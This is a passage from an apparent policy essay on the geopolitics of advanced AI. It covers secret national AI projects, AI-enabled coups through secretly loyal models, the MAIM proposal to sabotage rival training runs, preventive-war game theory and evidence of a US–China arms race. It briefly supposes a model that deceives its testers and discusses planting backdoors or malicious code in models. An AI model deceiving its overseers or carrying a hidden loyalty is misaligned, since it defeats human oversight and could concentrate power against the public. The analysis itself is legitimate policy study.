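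A secret AI project could fail in the same ways. If a model deceived its testers, the people who knew might be unable to warn other laboratories, and their superiors might not want to report a delay. There is little sign that the Pentagon would be more careful than the companies. Hegseth has ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". A different administration might be more cautious, but it would face the same secrecy and pressure to stay ahead.

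### Concentration of power

A leader who wants to seize or keep power illegally normally needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Aschenbrenner warned that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey him perfectly, which would remove the danger of a coup or popular uprising. He was thinking of China, but the mechanism would work in any country.

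*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen in a democracy. A leader could deploy AI that was openly loyal to him, someone could hide a secret loyalty in AI that others trusted, or a small group could have advanced systems that nobody else had. A central project would make the third more likely by design, and would give anyone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty a single place to do it.

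The Pentagon probably requested "minimal refusal rates" to make models more useful for ordinary work, but a model that never refused an order would also carry out an illegal one. Developers could train military AI to reject clearly unlawful commands, as soldiers must. Under the September ruling, however, a supplier that does this without the Pentagon's agreement may count as a supply-chain risk.

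Leaving AI to private companies has a similar danger, since an executive could also plant a secret loyalty in the systems or keep the best ones for himself. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats proposals for central control as a familiar reaction to any powerful new technology, which may be true but does not explain who would stop such an executive. The government could at least investigate him, and his competitors would have their own systems. Both checks would be weaker if the government ran the only advanced project.

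The dispute with Anthropic shows the value of keeping the builder and the user separate. A company refused a demand, two courts examined the matter in public, and the judges disagreed. Inside a secret project, a general's order might have ended the same dispute. A central project could recreate some of this separation by giving Congress, the courts and an independent safety body access from the beginning. Congress transferred the atomic programme to a civilian commission only in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Adding outside control a year late might not work with AI that could improve itself, because the people in charge could by then have the means to refuse it.

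## Stopping a rival by sabotage or attack

A government that takes control of its own AI companies still has no authority over a rival's. If it believes the rival is about to set off an intelligence explosion and cannot get an agreement, it may try to stop the work by force, for instance by hacking a training run to spoil it or destroying a data centre with missiles.

Four terms are easy to confuse. Sabotage means damaging a project by stealth, usually in a way the attacker can deny. A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, even though no enemy attack is imminent. Pre-emption is a strike against an enemy that is about to strike. Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting, so a state that threatens sabotage as a deterrent hopes never to carry it out.

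Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks and assassinations, like missile strikes, as preventive attacks when their purpose is to hold back a rival's AI. He notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. Leaders therefore have a reason to call any attack pre-emptive. But bombing a data centre because the AI inside might one day disarm the attacking state would be preventive.

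Either the stronger or the weaker side might attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A country that had just reached AGI might attack other countries' data centres to remain the only one with AGI. Most of the debate is about the country falling behind, however, because decline can make even a cautious government consider war.

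### How decline can make war look rational

War is hard to explain because it is wasteful. James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states could do better by agreeing to whatever outcome the war would have produced, without fighting. One reason they may fail to agree is that a rising state cannot bind itself. It can promise to treat its rival well later, but once it is stronger nobody can hold it to the promise. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each of its rival's small losses with a concession now, but it may have nothing large enough to offer if the shift is sudden.

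A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights now and p2 if it fights later, at a cost of c1 or c2. Fighting now is worth 2p1 − c1. The most that peace can offer is the whole prize now, plus whatever the rival has to concede later to avoid a war at that point. The rival will concede no more than the declining state could expect from fighting then, which is p2 − c2, or nothing if that is negative. War now pays if

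2p1 − c1 > 1 + max(0, p2 − c2).

If the declining state has a 60% chance of winning now but only 5% later, and war does it 0.05 in damage in either period, fighting now is worth 1.15 and peace at most 1. The state would fight even if its rival offered it everything today. If nuclear retaliation raises the damage from fighting now to 0.5, war is worth only 0.7 and the state keeps the peace. The shift in power causes the war in the first case. If the state's chance of winning stayed at 60%, peace could be worth up to 1.55, and the two sides could find a deal at either level of damage.

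Two periods may be too few to model superintelligence, since the loser might remain subordinate permanently. If there are ten periods and the declining state gets nothing after the first, war at the higher cost is worth 5.5 to it, while peace is worth 1. Retaliation would have to cost more than 5 to prevent war. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, but the example shows why believing that defeat would be permanent is so dangerous, even if the belief is false.

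The model's biggest omission is that sabotage may only delay the rival, whereas a war in the model settles everything. Suppose the two states now share the prize equally, and the weaker one will get nothing next period unless it acts. Sabotage with a 60% chance of postponing the shift by one period is worth 0.3 of the prize, minus the harm from any retaliation. Afterwards the saboteur faces the same choice against a better-guarded project.

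The model also assumes that leaders know their chances of winning, which nobody does in this case, and that someone will benefit from winning, which might not happen if the winner lost control of its AI. It also leaves out the possibility that the rising state slows down, which would remove the reason for war if its rival could verify the slowdown.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of AI training data, at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that helps to deter nuclear war.

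The argument is that a country's survival is at stake when a rival approaches superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The threatened country will therefore not wait, and AI projects are easy to damage. Every state should thus expect a bid for sole control to bring sabotage, and should hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already roughly the situation, and that governments should make it more stable.

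They describe a series of steps that a state could take against a threatening project:

1. Spy on it.
2. Sabotage it covertly, through insiders who tamper with the model or its data, or hackers who quietly make training go badly.
3. Openly attack its cooling systems or power supply with cyber weapons.
4. Attack its data centres physically, which they think is probably unnecessary.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

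Several measures are supposed to keep states near the top of this list. Governments would tell each other what they would do and when, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. In a more developed version, inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, would check data centres, and chips would report their location.

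Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that, if so, it would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. The numbers are guesses, but they show that a theory can probably be wrong even when each of its steps is plausible.

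No public Chinese document seems to adopt MAIM or anything like it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Michael Mazarr of RAND offers some evidence against this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view has little reason to risk a war over a training run. Delaney and MAIM's defenders both point out that Russia might be quicker to act because it has little hope of catching up by itself.

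### Seeing the project and agreeing on a red line

A state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack too early if it knows only a little. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

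The danger exists even without a policy of preparing to attack, but such a policy makes the consequences of a bad guess worse, because the weapons are ready and leaders have promised to use them. The best information would also have to come from inside the company, since satellites show little of what a data centre is doing.

The required level of security is also hard to achieve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) note that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. They think visibility is probably high today, since advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. American policy already reduces this openness, because Trump's June order calls for measures against theft, which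 also keep out observers and saboteurs.

Even with good information, a state has to decide what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold, because a country knows when it has been bombed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM lacks such a threshold. Delaney adds that the leader in AI could advance by "salami-slicing", using a few more chips and slightly larger training runs each time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

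Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as a red line. That is clearer than "AGI", but research becomes autonomous by degrees. If Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 90% of its research, with light supervision, a rival would have to decide whether to believe the figure and whether it was close enough to full autonomy.

MAIM's defenders also say that deterrence can work without defining exactly what would trigger a response. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

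A government can easily avoid the hostile acts in these examples, but companies do AI research every day for commercial reasons, so a vague threat against it could amount to a threat against ordinary business. The ambiguity might deter a reckless project, but it might also convince the rival that an attack will come whatever it does.

A better reply is that small attacks can show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate. If China began with a minor cyberattack, the United States would learn that its AI development had gone too far for China and would still have time to negotiate. But this works only if the Americans know who attacked and why, and a company whose training run fails might blame its own engineers.

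### Striking in time and doing enough damage

MAIM also requires enough time to attack after a state detects the danger and before it is too late to stop the rival project. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that once AI does all the research, it might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Neither side can point to a precedent. RAND also objects that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack, so the threat is least effective against the fastest project.

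A saboteur could use a window of a few months only if it had prepared well beforehand, because hackers often need a long time to get into a well-guarded network and learn how it works. A state that relied on MAIM would want to break into its rival's data centres and power companies years in advance and keep that access ready. Similar preparation may already be happening for other reasons. American agencies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into power, water and communications networks to prepare for disruption in a crisis. China denies responsibility. Discovering similar access at an AI laboratory could itself start a crisis, because the laboratory's owner could not tell whether the intruder was enforcing a red line or preparing for war.

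The damage would also have to last. Hendrycks and Khoja say today's projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply of the best chips is also fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

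Mazarr's objection applies to destroying a country's whole AI industry, but an attacker may not need to do that. Much of the most advanced training happens at a few of the largest sites, and disabling those could delay a particular project. The delay might be short, because the company running the project would move the work to other data centres. It could also spread training across many sites or build underground, but both would take time and money, which might let the attacker catch up.

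Making a rival doubt its AI can sometimes work as well as damaging it. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so. The Pentagon would then hesitate to trust the model with weapons or war plans, and it could not easily prove that the claim was false. Such a bluff would be cheap and kill nobody, but it would do little to stop the company that built the model from using it for research unless the company also believed the claim.

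Physical attacks are much riskier. China's known intercontinental missiles are designed for nuclear warheads, so a launch at a data centre in Texas would look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney's list of possible attacks ends with high-altitude nuclear explosions, which Vermeer considered as a last resort against an escaped AI. These could set American AI back by years, but they would be aimed at more than AI.

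### Deterring a rival without starting a war

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a more basic problem with threatening to attack a rival's AI project. The rival loses the project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, and if the two losses are equal, the threat gives it no reason to stop.

Suppose a state that races has an 80% chance of being sabotaged. If sabotage would leave it no worse off than stopping, it should race, because it has a 20% chance of winning and nothing more to lose. It will hold back only if sabotage would leave it worse off than stopping, by more than a quarter of the prize's value.

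A state that stops its AI project loses less than one that is bombed, because it keeps the data centres and existing models that bombing might destroy. Spoiling a training run also does much less damage than destroying a building. This is a built-in difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because more damaging attacks would deter better but are also more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The threat might push the rival towards less dangerous methods, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused all inspections and hardened its sites anyway, everyone would know its intentions and could "consider sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a rival down and learn about it, but after sabotage has failed, the remaining steps are mostly larger attacks.

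Sabotage is hard to deter. According to Mueller, a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI industry to destroy its rival's, so threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter it. Threatening something worse, such as a missile strike in response to a cyberattack, may not be credible. Covert attacks are even harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller adds, however, that an attack small enough to hide will often have small effects.

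MAIM's defenders say it works even if nobody identifies the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage itself discourages a bid for AI dominance. That is true for a developer who only wants to know whether the project will succeed, but a president also wants to know whom to blame and could retaliate against the wrong country.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading, as both sides partly admit. Under MAD, neither side gains by attacking first because the other can still retaliate, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival's AI becomes too powerful. Mazarr and his colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid, and that they see MAIM as a stopgap for the years until states can build an inspection system. They also argue that states would rush to attack even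 without MAIM, and that the aggressive act is pursuing total dominance, not sabotage in self-defence.

Whether someone should prefer MAIM to the alternatives depends partly on how likely they think a loss of control is. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high, the same as under an American national project and higher than if governments mostly left companies alone. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in either of those cases, because sabotage would slow development. Delaney makes a similar point. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some danger of war to get one, but someone who thinks the safety problem is manageable, or expects a nuclear war to be especially terrible, probably should not.

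MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses a version of the idea that depends less on rivalry. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international ban backed by states willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". States would then be using force to uphold a rule they had already accepted, which makes the red line clearer. Enforcing the ban against a nuclear power would still be extremely dangerous.

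Other critics would rather make sabotage harder. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry partly so that nobody expects to gain by attacking it, and Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's AI. These plans conflict with MAIM, which requires states to leave their projects exposed. Mueller points out that a government can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. The United States would also find it difficult to keep its projects vulnerable on purpose, because private companies own most of the sites and would have to agree to leave them open to a Chinese attack.

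### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to prevent an intelligence explosion. The closest evidence comes from efforts to stop nuclear weapons.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid, but Israel suffered no serious consequences.

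The 1981 raid on Osirak closed off one route to a bomb and seems to have made Iraq more determined to find another. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, which led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much better-funded programme to enrich uranium. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and the programme ended only after the Gulf War and years of UN inspections. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both views could be right, since a raid can delay a bomb and also make the next programme bigger and harder to find.

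Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. It took several years to develop, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 machines. It is the model for MAIM's covert sabotage, in which a training run would appear to go normally but produce a disappointing system.

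David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay was more doubtful in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), because Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. The attack did not start a war, which supports the defenders of MAIM. But American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks. Stuxnet also only postponed the problem, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Natanz.

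The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the country's first test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help restrain China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied options including air strikes and sabotage by agents.

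Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, since the American arsenal was much larger. An attack might miss important sites, and China could rebuild any that were hit. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed not to attack without provocation, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

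American intelligence had been poor, even though satellites had photographed the test site. In August analysts had judged a Chinese test unlikely before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China was using enriched uranium. A raid aimed at plutonium production could therefore have missed the more important uranium enrichment plant.

These decisions fit the model fairly well. Israel attacked because it expected a disastrous shift and thought an attack would do it little harm, while Washington waited because it expected a small shift and possibly a large war. A race to superintelligence could combine the disastrous shift that Begin feared with the large war that Johnson's advisers wanted to avoid, and none of these cases shows what leaders would do if they faced both. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, but Iran could not retaliate with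 nuclear weapons. The American decision over China is closer to MAIM in that one respect, because China then had an alliance treaty with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union, though the two had fallen out.

The historical delays are also hard to apply to AI. A two-year delay might matter a great deal if AI could improve itself within months, especially if governments used the time to negotiate. But replacing chips may be quicker than rebuilding a reactor, and if thieves or employees had copied the software, those copies would survive an attack on the building.

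### Whether officers favour preventive war

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) that military officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, because they tend to think war will come sooner or later and that it makes sense to fight while the odds are good. Their training also favours taking the offensive, and they pay less attention to diplomatic damage and to governing a defeated country. Sagan therefore worried about new nuclear states with weak civilian control of the military.

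Some of his best evidence comes from the United States. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, several senior Air Force officers favoured attacking before it could build a large arsenal. General Orvil Anderson told a reporter in 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering a deliberate war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. President Eisenhower rejected preventive war as a policy later that year.

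Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan for years, thought soldiers were often more cautious than this suggests. Richard Betts found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that American officers were no more eager than civilian advisers to enter a conflict, but wanted to use more force once they were in one. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi reached a similar conclusion from surveys and historical data in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). Some civilians have also favoured preventive war. In 1950, Francis Matthews, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested starting a war for peace.

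The nuclear cases do not clearly support Sagan either. Begin ordered the Osirak raid even though the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, opposed it. Kennedy pushed his officials to consider action against China. A leader's fear may matter more than whether the advisers are military officers or civilians.

Betts's finding may be the more useful one for AI, because MAIM depends on stopping after a limited attack. An officer who did not want to begin a sabotage campaign might still recommend a larger attack if the first failed. Civilian leaders may also see less of a campaign's early stages. Covert action by the CIA needs the president's written approval, but a 2018 law exempts secret military operations in cyberspace from that requirement by treating them as a traditional military activity. The president and the defence secretary can still set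 limits, but officers could have more freedom to prepare an attack on a data centre's computers than to prepare a bombing raid on the building.

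## Whether states are in an arms race

A government is more likely to consider attacking a rival's AI if it believes the two are racing, and American officials often say their country is in a race. An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side's effort drives the other's. The test is whether one country would do less if the other did. Rising spending on both sides doesn't prove there is a race, because each side might have its own reasons to spend.

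Commercial rivals also react to one another, but they compete for customers, and an agreement between governments would not necessarily stop them. Armies modernise because equipment wears out and technology improves, and two armies can do this for years without reacting much to each other. A race to a fixed goal, such as landing people on the Moon, ends when someone reaches it, whereas an arms race can go on for decades.

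Talk of a race to superintelligence treats AI both as something the two sides accumulate and as a prize for whoever gets there first. The difference matters because a country in an arms race can slow down when its rival does, but a country that wants the prize may keep going even without a rival.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, described an arms race with two equations in *Arms and Insecurity* (1949):

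dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level is rising. A country arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky), slows down as its own arms become a burden (ax), and also arms at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to the rival's arsenal (g). The other equation describes the rival in the same way.

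For AI, x could be the computing power and research that one country puts into its most advanced systems. Then k is how strongly that country reacts to its rival's progress. The burden, a, includes money, electricity and public opposition. The historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that such opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects in 2025. Richardson meant g to cover ambitions and grievances, but for AI it would also have to cover ordinary commercial demand.

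Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 0.5 and g = 1. If neither reacts to the other (k = 0), each settles at a level of 2. If k is 0.3, each settles at 5, so more than half of what each builds is a response to the rival. If k is 0.4, each settles at 10, and if k is 0.5 or more, the build-up never levels off. In general, the build-up levels off only if ab is greater than kl.

However, the level alone does not show whether the countries are in a race. If k stays at 0.3 but commercial demand doubles g, both also end up at 10, as they would if each reacted more strongly to its rival.

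Richardson tested his model on the budgets of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913 and found a close fit, but five years of data is too little to prove much. The model also assumes that each country can see what the other has. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments would be reacting to guesses. The equations also have no end point, so they describe a long military rivalry better than a race to superintelligence.

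### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. An arms race can therefore happen without an aggressor. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains that states with basically compatible goals can still end up competing, or even at war.

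Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. At least the second condition holds for AI. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software, but the same model could also find weaknesses to attack. Ferguson estimates that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China. Chinese officials could not know that Americans would use it only for repairs, and if the reports about the NSA are right, Americans also used it for other purposes.

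Exaggerated reports of a military capability can have the same effect on adversaries as a real one. Ferguson thinks the press almost certainly overstated AI's importance in the American campaign against Iran, and that the reports almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

A rivalry is not a security dilemma if one government wants to dominate the other, because the other's fear is then accurate and reassurance won't help. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". Officials may have meant little more than market share, but a cautious reader in Beijing could hardly rely on that.

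### Two payoff tables

Game theorists use two simple games to describe such situations. The numbers below follow an example in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025). Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. The games differ only in the payoff for racing alone. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

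In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays 5:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, because it gets a payoff of 5 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

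In the stag hunt, racing alone pays only 2:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a hare. Here the United States prefers to hold back if China does, and races only if it expects China to race. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that China will too. If its payoff from holding back while China races were -4 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 83% sure. Two countries can therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still race because they don't trust each other enough.

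The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once racing alone is at least as good for a country as joint restraint. Even then, countries that expect to face the same choice again can sometimes cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that possibility, since the loser might never be able to punish the winner.

### How beliefs change the game

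*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how a government's beliefs determine which game it is playing. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the model, two states choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which reduces both states' payoffs by C.

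In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under the formulas, the states' situation then depends on how bad a loss of control would be (C). If C is less than about 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is only half as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9.

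A government's situation is more like a prisoner's dilemma the more decisive it thinks winning would be, and more like a stag hunt the worse it thinks the shared danger is. If it thinks losing control of AI would be twice as bad as winning would be good, it is in a stag hunt even if the winner takes all.

That result depends heavily on the 15%. If a leader thinks the chance of losing control is only 1% but expects the same gain in speed, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. Such a leader might accept that a runaway AI would be terrible and still prefer to race.

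A lead also changes when each state should race. If one state would have an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state would still race against a pausing leader until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, only the weaker state races, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would make a pause more likely. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked. The AI incidents of 2026 are probably better evidence of growing concern.

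Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a well-informed government would see the danger without waiting for an accident. Anyone who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage should also expect that a loss of control would be disastrous and that rivals would consider attacking. Informed and rational states should therefore be in a stag hunt.

This is a good argument against a government that accepts all the premises. But it is not unusual for a leader to believe in the prize and dismiss the danger, even if that may be inconsistent. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which is doubtful because both can use the same data centres.

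### American words and decisions

American leaders increasingly cite rivals as a reason to develop AI quickly. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries, according to the conservative outlet Townhall (2026). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States cannot lose, Népszava reported, citing Politico. His remark became public after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Trump sided with the Pentagon and said that people would keep control of advanced AI. In the model's terms, he believes the prize is large and the danger small, which would put him in the prisoner's dilemma.

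Officials have many reasons to talk like this, including budgets and elections, so their decisions are better evidence. On 21 May Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary testing of new models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to get in the way. He signed a weaker version 12 days later. If Trump meant what he said, he loosened a safety measure because of China, which is the kind of reaction that defines an arms race. But Ferguson also cites a Politico report that the order was delayed because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed it.

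Chip policy is less consistent. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, according to The Cipher Brief. Rendall and colleagues take the looser export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales reply that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that view, the sales are another way to compete.

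The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China the most capable competitor in AI and, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), described it as "driving AI adoption at scale". Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Her statement does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China had already set the 2030 date in a 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation.

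### Chinese aims and the gap between the two countries

Chinese policy puts more emphasis on using AI widely than on reaching superintelligence. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could want this for economic growth alone, regardless of what the United States was doing.

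Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how race rhetoric affects regulation, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are so opaque that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. A secret programme would leave few traces in either.

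Some evidence points towards a race. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion, though he speaks for a company rather than the Chinese state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that China should guard against risks from frontier technologies and give its "national strategic assets" special protection. Ferguson reads this as rational insecurity about American AI, but a security minister would probably say the same about any valuable technology.

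Chips provide better evidence that China is reacting. The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia had delivered none of the approved H200s because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls, but it would have less reason to refuse American chips if it trusted its access to them.

The Chinese armed forces have been reacting to American military AI for about a decade. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, Elsa Kania found that American defence programmes had strongly influenced the army's early thinking about AI. Some Chinese officers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, meaning combat too fast for people to follow rather than a machine that improves itself. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. The United States is also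 reacting to China. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers.

The gap between American and Chinese models is small enough for a race, but it doesn't prove that there is one, because a country can stay close by copying without making a comparable effort of its own. The Cipher Brief gives estimates that the best openly available Chinese models are three to six months behind, and cites a broader estimate from Epoch AI of about seven months. One security specialist told the outlet that China also has models it does not release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. No American ally is close enough to be a serious third competitor. Ferguson notes that the best model from Mistral, which he considers Europe's only real AI company,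 ranked 114th on one leaderboard.

The United States and China seem to be in an arms race over drones and other military uses of AI, and partly over chips, since each has changed its plans in response to the other. There is no comparable public evidence that both governments are racing to build superintelligence. American officials talk as though they are, but neither government is publicly known to have a central project to do so.

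### Two races at once

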